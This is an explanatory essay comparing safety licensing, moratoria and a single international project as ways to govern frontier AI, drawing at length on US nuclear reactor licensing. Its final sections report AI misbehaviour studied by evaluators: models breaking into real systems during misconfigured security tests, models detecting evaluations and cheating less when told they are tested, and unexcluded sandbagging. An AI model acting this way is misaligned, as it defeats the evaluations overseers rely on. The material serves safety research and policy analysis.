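# Controlling frontier AI development through safety requirements, a moratorium or a single international project

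## The three models and the rule they share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Only a few companies can build such systems, and they have mostly decided for themselves when one is safe enough. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians have argued for a stricter rule under which nobody may develop frontier AI until there is adequate evidence that it is safe.

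Three models would put that rule into practice. Under the safety-requirement model, anyone may develop frontier AI after satisfying a regulator that it is safe enough. Under the moratorium model, nobody may develop AI beyond a stated limit until a stated condition is met. Under the international-project model, only one jointly governed international laboratory may develop AI beyond such a limit. Advocates of safety requirements cite the licensing of nuclear reactors as a precedent. Advocates of a moratorium cite biologists' 1974 halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms). Advocates of a single project cite CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

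The models differ on four points.

| | Safety-requirement model | Moratorium model | International-project model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may develop | Any developer that passes | Nobody above the limit | One international laboratory |
| Who judges the evidence | A regulator | Whoever the terms of the moratorium name | The laboratory's member governments, or inspectors they appoint |
| While evidence is missing | The developer that lacks it waits | Everyone waits | The laboratory studies the problem; everyone else waits |
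| How far the rule reaches | As far as the regulator's jurisdiction | In one country or, to be effective, all leading ones | Every country able to build frontier AI |

Under a moratorium, nobody may build the systems in question, so evidence about them has to come from smaller systems or from theory. Somebody has to decide in advance what evidence would count, and set this out in an exit condition, the statement of what must be true for the moratorium to end. An international laboratory reduces this problem because its staff can experiment under guard. But the governments that want the system built would then also judge whether to build it, a conflict of interest that independent regulators exist to avoid. The laboratory's monopoly also depends on a moratorium for everybody else, so this model has the same enforcement problems as a moratorium.

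The number of countries that adopt a model also matters. A country that licenses its own developers gains some safety even if no other country follows, but halting them alone may mostly change who builds the most advanced systems first.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

All three models need a line between frontier AI and the rest, and nearly every proposal draws it by counting the arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer feeds the model examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Each such computation is called a training run. Developers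 then refine the result in a cheaper stage, post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a sense of scale. One Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, which comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week at full speed. The total for a run is its training compute. (FLOP per second is something else, the speed of a machine, and some proposals limit that as well.)

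A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP and presumes that general-purpose models above it pose "systemic risk". Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a run of that size costs roughly $7 million, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding staff. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the EU threshold.

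The rule counts computation, rather than measuring what a system can do, mostly because of timing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. A rule about permission to develop needs a trigger that works beforehand, and a company about to spend millions on a training run has already estimated its compute. Compute is also easier to control. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) contrast it with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects that fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power. Sellers can refuse to supply them, inspectors can count them, and a small number of firms dominate the key steps in making them.

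Compute is a poor measure of danger, though. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call it "a very crude proxy". More compute tends to reduce errors in training, which tends to increase capability and, in turn, risk, but none of these relationships is exact. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. Post-training can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Developers also increasingly get results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and thresholds on training don't count this compute, which is used for inference. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to inference. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reaches much the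 same view.

That conclusion is easier to apply to some of the models than to others. A licensing regulator can filter by compute and then examine the system itself, whereas a moratorium prohibits any system above the threshold without further examination. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb is that cruder metrics should trigger lighter duties, and by that standard a ban attaches the heaviest possible duty to a very crude metric. Advocates of a ban can reply that Heim and Koessler also accept precautionary measures at a compute threshold if regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary, which an exit condition is supposed to allow. Advocates also disagree on where to set the threshold. Among the proposed international agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four name a threshold for an outright ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest is one five-hundredth of the compute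 used to train Grok 4. The highest is twice the Grok 4 figure and would have forbidden no training run known by mid-2026.

### Two kinds of harm, and who must prove what

The debate centers on two kinds of harm. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do damage, for example to write malicious code or get help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible.

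The evidence for misuse is firmer than the evidence for loss of control, at least for computer crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents that criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI. Loss of control would require systems that are able to undermine human control, that tend to do so, and that people deploy where they have the chance. The tendency could arise through misalignment, which means that a system behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Experts disagree sharply about the risk of losing control. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that date could not cause a loss of control but were improving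 in relevant areas.

The rule covers development as well as release, in large part because of the second kind of harm. A company can keep a model from the public and still lose control of it on its own computers or have the model's weights stolen.

The same experts describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may impose rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm from AI may come first. The burden of proof determines what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. A poorly understood system goes ahead if the regulator must show that it is dangerous, but waits if the developer must show that it is safe. The second rule is called affirmative safety, and Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) work out how to apply it to AI in *Affirmative safety*. The developer usually makes the case for a system through a safety case, which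 is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

One argument for placing the burden there comes from international law. In 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its case against French nuclear testing. Judge Weeramantry argued in a non-binding dissent that the burden should fall on the party threatening irreversible damage, because that party holds most of the information about the threat. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning to AI developers. The parallel is imperfect, because France presumably knew a good deal about its own bombs, while AI developers do not fully understand how their models work and cannot predict everything a model will do. But developers have the model, the training data and the staff, so they are best placed to find out. That seems a sufficient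 reason to ask them to, even though they may not succeed.

### Three readings of "guaranteed safe"

People who want AI to be "guaranteed safe" before anyone builds it may mean any of three standards, and a lot of argument comes from confusing them.

The strictest is mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three components. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects on the world are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Such a proof can cover inputs that testers never try. OpenAI had people test ChatGPT's underlying technology for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. However,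 if the world model leaves out something that matters, the system may be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

Nobody can yet do this for a whole frontier system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes a more modest version, in which guarantees cover only some parts of a system, for instance where researchers can turn what a model has learned into ordinary verified code. It illustrates the limit with a physicist who can write a program for steering a rocket after working out the method, but cannot write one for how they recognise their own mother.

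On the second reading, "guaranteed" means that the risk is below a threshold, the highest probability of a given harm that a regulator will accept. Dalrymple and colleagues also count a sound upper bound on the probability of harm as a guarantee, so even the technical literature does not use the word only for certainty. Wasil and colleagues offer illustrative thresholds of 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock, but they don't specify a unit, such as per model or per year. If companies release dozens of models a year, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per model allows much more risk than the same limit per year. Estimating the risk is a harder problem. Engineers can estimate how often a self-driving car fails by driving it a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. Nobody can estimate the frequency of a catastrophe that way, so the estimate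 has to be based on an understanding of how the system might fail, and for AI that understanding is limited.

The third standard is the considered confidence of experts. Qualified people look at the tests, the arguments and the developer's record, and conclude that the system is safe enough. A fair amount of serious regulation works this way, although it sounds like the weakest of the three standards and Dalrymple and colleagues object to relying on such informal arguments. American law, for example, requires "adequate protection" from nuclear reactors. According to a summary by William Ostendorff, a member of the commission that regulates them, published by the American Nuclear Society, the commission has wide discretion over whether a plant meets that standard and may decide case by case. The difficulty for AI is choosing which experts to ask, because they disagree so widely about loss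 of control.

None of these standards requires zero risk, and neither does any engineering regulator. A US court held in *Nader v. Ray* that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, and the safety goals that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986 describe "an acceptably low level of risk". A rule that required literal certainty about frontier AI would amount to a permanent ban, and the more careful advocates of the shared rule are not asking for that. The fact that nobody can prove a complex system perfectly safe is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the rule.

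### The proposals of 2023 and their precedents

The three models reached a wide public at almost the same time. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the government should license them. In the same few months, others called for a "CERN for AI". By the end of the year, a plan by Andrea Miotti had combined all three ideas (Miotti 2025, *Taking control*).

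In July 2023 came a more cautious survey. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the possibilities into four institutional models, each with relatives among existing bodies:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Its problems would be thin research and political interference.
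- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance, like the international agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy. Standards take years to agree, AI changes in months, and states would need a reason to join.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it. One relative is Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries; another is the Atomic Development Authority, proposed after the Second World War and never built. Sharing the benefits might also spread dangerous abilities.
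- An AI Safety Project would do safety research on the scale of CERN. Companies might refuse it access to their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the places where frontier AI is built.

The second is the closest to a safety requirement, applied internationally. None of the four is a moratorium, and neither the third nor the fourth would have a monopoly, so two of the three models now being debated, a moratorium and a single international project, go further than anything on this list.

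In 2023 no government had tried any of the three models on AI, so advocates had no results to cite and relied largely on precedents. A precedent can show that states or scientists once managed something similar, and sometimes how it went wrong. The practice is widespread. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers forty-nine proposals for new bodies and thirty-five commonly cited examples. It warns that analogies with organisations founded decades ago tend to understate how much has changed, since governments now often prefer to extend existing rules and institutions, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

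A precedent may also lack the feature its admirers need. Ho and colleagues cite CERN as a model for pooling researchers and equipment. CERN does this well, but it has never had the power to stop anyone else from doing particle physics.

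## Nuclear reactor licensing: permission only after a safety demonstration

Nuclear power already has the rule that advocates of safety requirements want for AI. In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without first satisfying a federal regulator that it is safe enough. The legal standard, "adequate protection", dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission originally applied it while also promoting nuclear power. Congress ended this conflict of interest in 1974 by splitting up the commission and giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

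Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, which uses Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor design, shows how the system works. Its operator, Southern Nuclear, applied for a licence in 2008, got one in 2012, received permission to load fuel in 2022 and began commercial operation in 2023.

### From the application to the first fuel

A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay. The heat is 6 or 7% of full power at first and still about 1% some hours later. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts. Most of reactor safety therefore consists of getting water to the core and keeping radioactive material inside the plant if that fails.

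The applicant has to submit a safety analysis report explaining how the plant will do this. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the report describes the design and the site, analyzes hypothetical accidents, and sets out the features that would prevent them or lessen their effects. The accidents the plant must be able to withstand are called design-basis accidents. One is the sudden break of the largest pipe that carries cooling water. Engineers assume the pipe has broken, usually add the failure of one safety component at the worst moment, and calculate with pessimistic assumptions whether the fuel survives.

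This method is called deterministic because it doesn't depend on how likely the accident is. Regulators adopted it when nobody could calculate that likelihood. To compensate, they relied on defence in depth, several layers of protection so that no single failure harms the public. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a thick containment building encloses the vessel. Backup cooling, sites away from large towns and evacuation plans add further layers.

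NRC staff check the application against the regulations and publish their evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, then gives its opinion, and the public can take part in a hearing. Older American plants needed one permit for construction and a second for operation. Vogtle 3 used a newer procedure that combines the two. Its application relied on a standard design that the NRC had already certified, so nobody could reopen questions settled during certification.

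The five commissioners approved the licence by 4 votes to 1 in February 2012, as Scheele (2012) reported in *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project*. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against it. The Fukushima accident had happened eleven months earlier, and he objected that the licence did not require the owners to apply the lessons of the accident before running the plant, according to a statement reported by the Christian Science Monitor.

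The licence let Southern Nuclear build the reactor but not start it. To start it, the company had to complete 398 inspections, tests and analyses showing that it had built what the licence described (Southern Company, *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step*, 2022). NRC staff reviewed the results and did their own inspections, then found on 3 August 2022 that the plant met every criterion (Federal Register, 2022). Full-time on-site inspectors continued to watch the fuel loading and start-up tests (NRC, 2022).

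The NRC can also withdraw its permission. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. When new information reveals a hazard, the NRC can impose requirements beyond its existing regulations. But if it wants to require improvements beyond adequate protection, it has to show a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost.

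### Estimating the probability of a meltdown

The *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the NRC in 1975, gave engineers a way to calculate how likely an accident was, called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with an initiating event, such as the loss of power from the grid, and draw an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Every path through the tree ends with either a cooled core or a damaged one. To find the probability at a branch, analysts draw a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

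Some invented round numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, each of which fails 1 time in 100, and in 1 case in 10 the crew can't restore power before the fuel overheats. If the generators fail independently, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. The frequency of core damage along this path is then

1/20 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 2 million per year.

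Analysts add up the frequencies of all the paths to get the plant's core-damage frequency. They can then estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

The weak point is the assumption that the generators fail independently. If both are in the same basement, one flood can stop them both. If that happens in even 1 in 1,000 power losses, the frequency rises about tenfold, to 1 in 200,000 per year. An analyst who doesn't think of the flood will get the lower figure and have no sign that it is wrong.

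The AP1000's calculated core-damage frequency is about 1 in 4 million per year. That figure covers faults that arise inside the plant while it runs at power, and excludes earthquakes, fires and floods.

The NRC uses risk assessment to supplement its engineering rules. Its policy (Federal Register, 1995) calls risk assessment "a valuable complement to deterministic engineering approaches". In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements.

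### The 1986 safety goals

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 pushed the NRC to state how safe a reactor should be. Its answer came in August 1986, in a policy statement that lawyers cite as 51 FR 30028. There are two general goals. Individuals should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from a nuclear plant. The risk to society should be no greater than that of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, or at least comparable, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two numerical objectives show whether plants achieve the goals:

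- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents.
- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Cancer kills roughly 2 in 1,000 Americans a year, so the second objective allows about 2 additional deaths a year per million people.

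These are goals, not conditions of a licence. An NRC staff paper states that the policy "was not a regulation". According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commissioners told their staff in 1990 that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The staff were to use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole were strict enough, not whether to license a particular plant. That decision still depended on the plant, its site and the regulations.

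Papers on AI policy sometimes misstate this objective. Miotti writes that developers must show that a reactor has a less than 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for people nearby. The objective limits the size of the increase to 0.1% of the cancer risk people already face, not the probability of any increase, and applicants do not have to meet it to get a licence. Wasil and colleagues write that plants must keep the risk of fatalities below 0.1%, but they explain the figure correctly in a footnote. A 0.1% yearly risk of death would be about 500 times what the cancer objective allows.

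The NRC also derived more practical targets, because it is easier to calculate damage to a reactor than deaths from cancer. The main one is a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If the core is damaged, the containment should fail in at most 1 case in 10. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000 per year, the figure NRC guidance uses for a large early release. This is a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can leave. The 1986 statement had also proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 per year for any large release. Staff spent years trying to define "large", found that any workable definition would make the limit far stricter than the health objectives, and gave up in 1993.

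*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says reactor designs must show that they meet the 1-in-10,000 figure. This is closer to the truth than the cancer claim, since applicants for new designs submit a risk assessment and compare the result with the target. But the commissioners wrote in 1990 that the derived targets "are not to be imposed as requirements themselves".

### What the target means for 440 reactors

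A frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year sounds remote, but the world has about 440 power reactors. If each of them only just met the target, the expected number of core-damage events would be

440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 per year,

or one about every 23 years. This is an average. The chance of at least one event in a given 23-year period would be about 63%.

The record is slightly worse than the target. Power reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, in which the target would predict two events. There have been three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. With two expected, chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time. Fukushima involved three reactors, however, which brings the number of cores to five. Chance would produce five or more only about one time in twenty if the failures were independent,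 but a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. The historical frequency is about 1 in 7,000 per reactor-year counting accidents and 1 in 4,000 counting cores, and higher if one includes partial melting at early plants such as Saint-Laurent in France.

Operating experience is enough to roughly check a figure of 1 in 10,000, but not the figure for the AP1000. At that rate, a world fleet of 440 such reactors would have one core-damage event in more than 9,000 years, so believing the figure requires trusting the model that produced it.

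There are decent reasons to believe such models, at least in part. The physics of neutrons and heat is well understood. Pumps, valves and generators are ordinary machines, and operators have tested and repaired enough of them to know how often they fail. Engineers designed each part for a purpose, so an analyst can trace how one failure leads to another. If the analysis is wrong, the containment may still hold. AI developers lack most of this. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no complete blueprint of an AI model's internal logic, because it emerges from training without anyone designing it.

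### What went wrong in three accidents

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment held and very little radioactive material got out. Regulators had concentrated on breaks in large pipes and paid much less attention to small leaks made worse by human error. A valve had stuck in a similar way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

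The Chernobyl reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, could become more powerful as its cooling water boiled away. Its control rods could also briefly increase the power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Soviet specialists had seen the problem with the rods at another plant in 1983, but nobody properly warned the operators. During a test in April 1986, the crew disabled safety systems and ran the reactor in an unstable state, and it exploded. The reactor had no Western-style containment building.

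The reactors at Fukushima, in Japan, shut down correctly after an earthquake. Then a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the plant, which its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. The water flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, the common-cause failure in the example above. TEPCO's calculations had shown in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had put off acting on them.

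The Japanese regulator could have insisted, but it belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 an investigation by the Japanese parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. This is called regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The United States has had milder cases. In 2001 NRC staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers soon found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense.

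Fukushima also exposed a gap in the American goals. Radiation killed few people, if any, but well over 100,000 had to leave their homes. The 1986 goals cover only deaths, so they set no limit on displacement or contaminated land. NRC staff had pointed this out in 1997 and again in 2000, but the commission chose not to revise the policy.

### Safe, uneconomic or both

Critics of the NRC argue that licensing has made nuclear power too expensive to build. Their best evidence comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when the NRC changed its requirements while dozens of plants were under construction, especially after Three Mile Island. Utilities had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and received a full licence in 1989, but never ran commercially. Local governments had refused to take part in the evacuation plan the licence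 required, and the state then arranged to close the plant.

Vogtle is weaker evidence for the critics. The estimated cost of the whole two-reactor project rose from $14 billion when the NRC licensed it to $32–34 billion by January 2022, according to Industrial Info Resources, so most of the growth came after the licence. The builders had started with unfinished detailed drawings and inexperienced suppliers, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. Licensing still played some part, because changes to the approved design could need the NRC's consent. South Korea also licenses its reactors and has built them far more cheaply by repeating the same designs with the same firms. Licensing alone does not seem to make reactors unaffordable, but changing the rules or the design halfway through construction seems to raise costs a lot.

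It is hard to measure how much safety the money bought. The United States has had one serious meltdown at a commercial plant in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the containment that its rules required worked. But utilities have their own reasons to avoid destroying an expensive reactor, and after 1979 they set up an industry body to inspect one another. The nearest thing to a comparison is Chernobyl, whose reactor could not have been licensed in the United States. This suggests that licensing prevented at least the worst designs.

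A reactor regulator also has little reason to count the deaths from coal plants that run in place of nuclear ones. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates. The committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause fewer than two cancer deaths for the same output. If strict licensing led utilities to burn coal instead, it may have caused more deaths than it prevented. Licensing probably made nuclear power both safe and uneconomic, but nobody has a reliable figure for either effect.

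American politicians have recently sided with the critics, at least about speed. In 2024 Congress passed a law to make licensing faster, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that followed. Under a rule completed in October 2026, most contested hearings should finish in about a year and will begin before the staff complete their technical review. The standards for a licence stay the same, according to *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (Newsroom America, 2026). *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November the NRC narrowed the advisory committee's reviews to issues that matter for safety, such as "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The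 NRC will also let applicants rely on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Applicants still bear the burden of proof, but independent experts will examine fewer of their claims. It is too early to know whether safety will suffer.

### The weak international layer

Everything described so far depends on national law. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, publishes detailed safety standards, but they bind member states only if the states adopt them or accept the agency's help with a project. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but they do not license reactors, and the agency cannot close an unsafe one.

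Governments adopted the main treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in 1994, after Chernobyl, and it took effect in 1996. Each member must have a licensing system, forbid anyone to run a reactor without a licence, require safety assessments before construction, and keep its regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. Members report on their own performance, normally every three years, and question one another at a review meeting. The convention contains no sanctions, and no inspectors check the reports. It relies on peer pressure and each country's interest in avoiding an accident.

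Japan had belonged to the convention from the start, yet in 2011 its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required new reactors to be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and older ones to be upgraded towards the same standard where possible. The United States, Russia and other countries opposed it. In 2015 the members adopted the Vienna Declaration instead, which contains similar principles but is not legally binding.

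## Proposals to make AI developers prove safety first

Affirmative safety would put an AI developer in roughly the position of a company applying to build a reactor. Miotti would prohibit development above a compute threshold until the developer has shown that it is safe, and would require another demonstration before the system reaches the public. Wasil and colleagues want the regulator to name the risks it cares about and set a limit for each. Together with later proposals, these ideas amount to a procedure of six steps:

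1. A developer plans a training run above a compute threshold, or its newest model reaches a capability that the regulator has named in advance, such as doing AI research unaided.
2. Before training, the developer submits a safety case. It covers what the model will probably be able to do, what could go wrong, how staff will contain it and why the remaining risk is below the limit.
3. Independent experts examine the case, with access to the developer's staff and records.
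4. The regulator allows the run, refuses it or attaches conditions. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer waits.
5. During training, the developer tests unfinished versions at agreed points and stops if the results contradict the safety case.
6. Once the model is finished and people can test it, the regulator decides whether anyone may use it, including the developer's own staff.

The regulator has to decide twice, once before training and once before use, because there is no model to test before training. At that stage the developer can only extrapolate from older or smaller models and describe its precautions. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends strict affirmative safety but concedes that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training. In practice, the regulator would mostly be deciding at first whether the developer can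 contain whatever the training run produces. The second decision has to cover use inside the developer's company, because a model could help build its successor, or sabotage that work, long before it is released to customers.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar but weaker. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) says Amodei wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Outside evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. This seems to leave the burden of proof on the government, since a company could go ahead unless officials stopped it.

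Testing for dangerous capabilities also lets developers continue by default until testers find something dangerous. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of the hardest software tasks it had. METR did not have enough hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, but judged the model likely unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. A developer that only has to stop when testers find danger could proceed after that result. Under affirmative safety, it would have to persuade the regulator that "likely unable" is good enough, or wait for harder tests.

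### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer could make into four categories:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the system might be able to, but the safeguards around it would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but would not try.
- Deference: other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge that it is safe.

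Real safety cases mix these kinds of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight claims. Among them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or more limited forms of misalignment. In one section, Claude reviews the assessment, which is a small step towards deference.

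Inability is the easiest of the four arguments to make, but it gets weaker with each generation of models. In November 2026, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain about this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The argument also depends on models lacking abilities that developers are working hard to give them.

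A control argument depends on the developer knowing what its safeguards are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Whether a model is connected to the internet is about the simplest fact in a control argument, and the people in charge got it wrong. Anthropic's first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, also missed some of the runs with internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident. The models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking, so these tests are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

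The evidence for trustworthiness comes mostly from watching how a model behaves. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR had found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests missed, and worried that the model could tell when it was being tested. Its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator that decides before release would not have that evidence. Weeks of safe use are also weak evidence about rare disasters. Wasil and colleagues quote Richard Feynman's warning, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, that surviving a poorly understood fault once does not guarantee surviving it again.

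Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic has scored transcripts of its automated audits for signs that a model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts showed this, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect directly by giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it was easy to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days'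 work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but good test results would be misleading if a model behaved better when it knew it was being tested.

### A safety case in miniature

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that is simple enough to follow from top to bottom. Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for holes in it. In simplified form, the argument is:

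1. Claim: when DeepMind uses the model internally, it cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own.
2. Premise: to cause such harm, the model would need to be as good as the best humans at avoiding detection, and would also need a basic understanding of its own situation.
3. Premise: the model lacks at least one of these abilities.
4. Evidence: it does badly on tests of both.

The reviewers doubted that severe harm takes such skill. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. The reviewers also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012 because of bad code. That example is weaker because the loss was below their $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

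The reviewers found a bigger gap between the evidence and the premise it supports. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model was not a top-level deceiver on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the ability in real use. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The reviewers add that these shortcomings reflect the state of the field, not just DeepMind's work.

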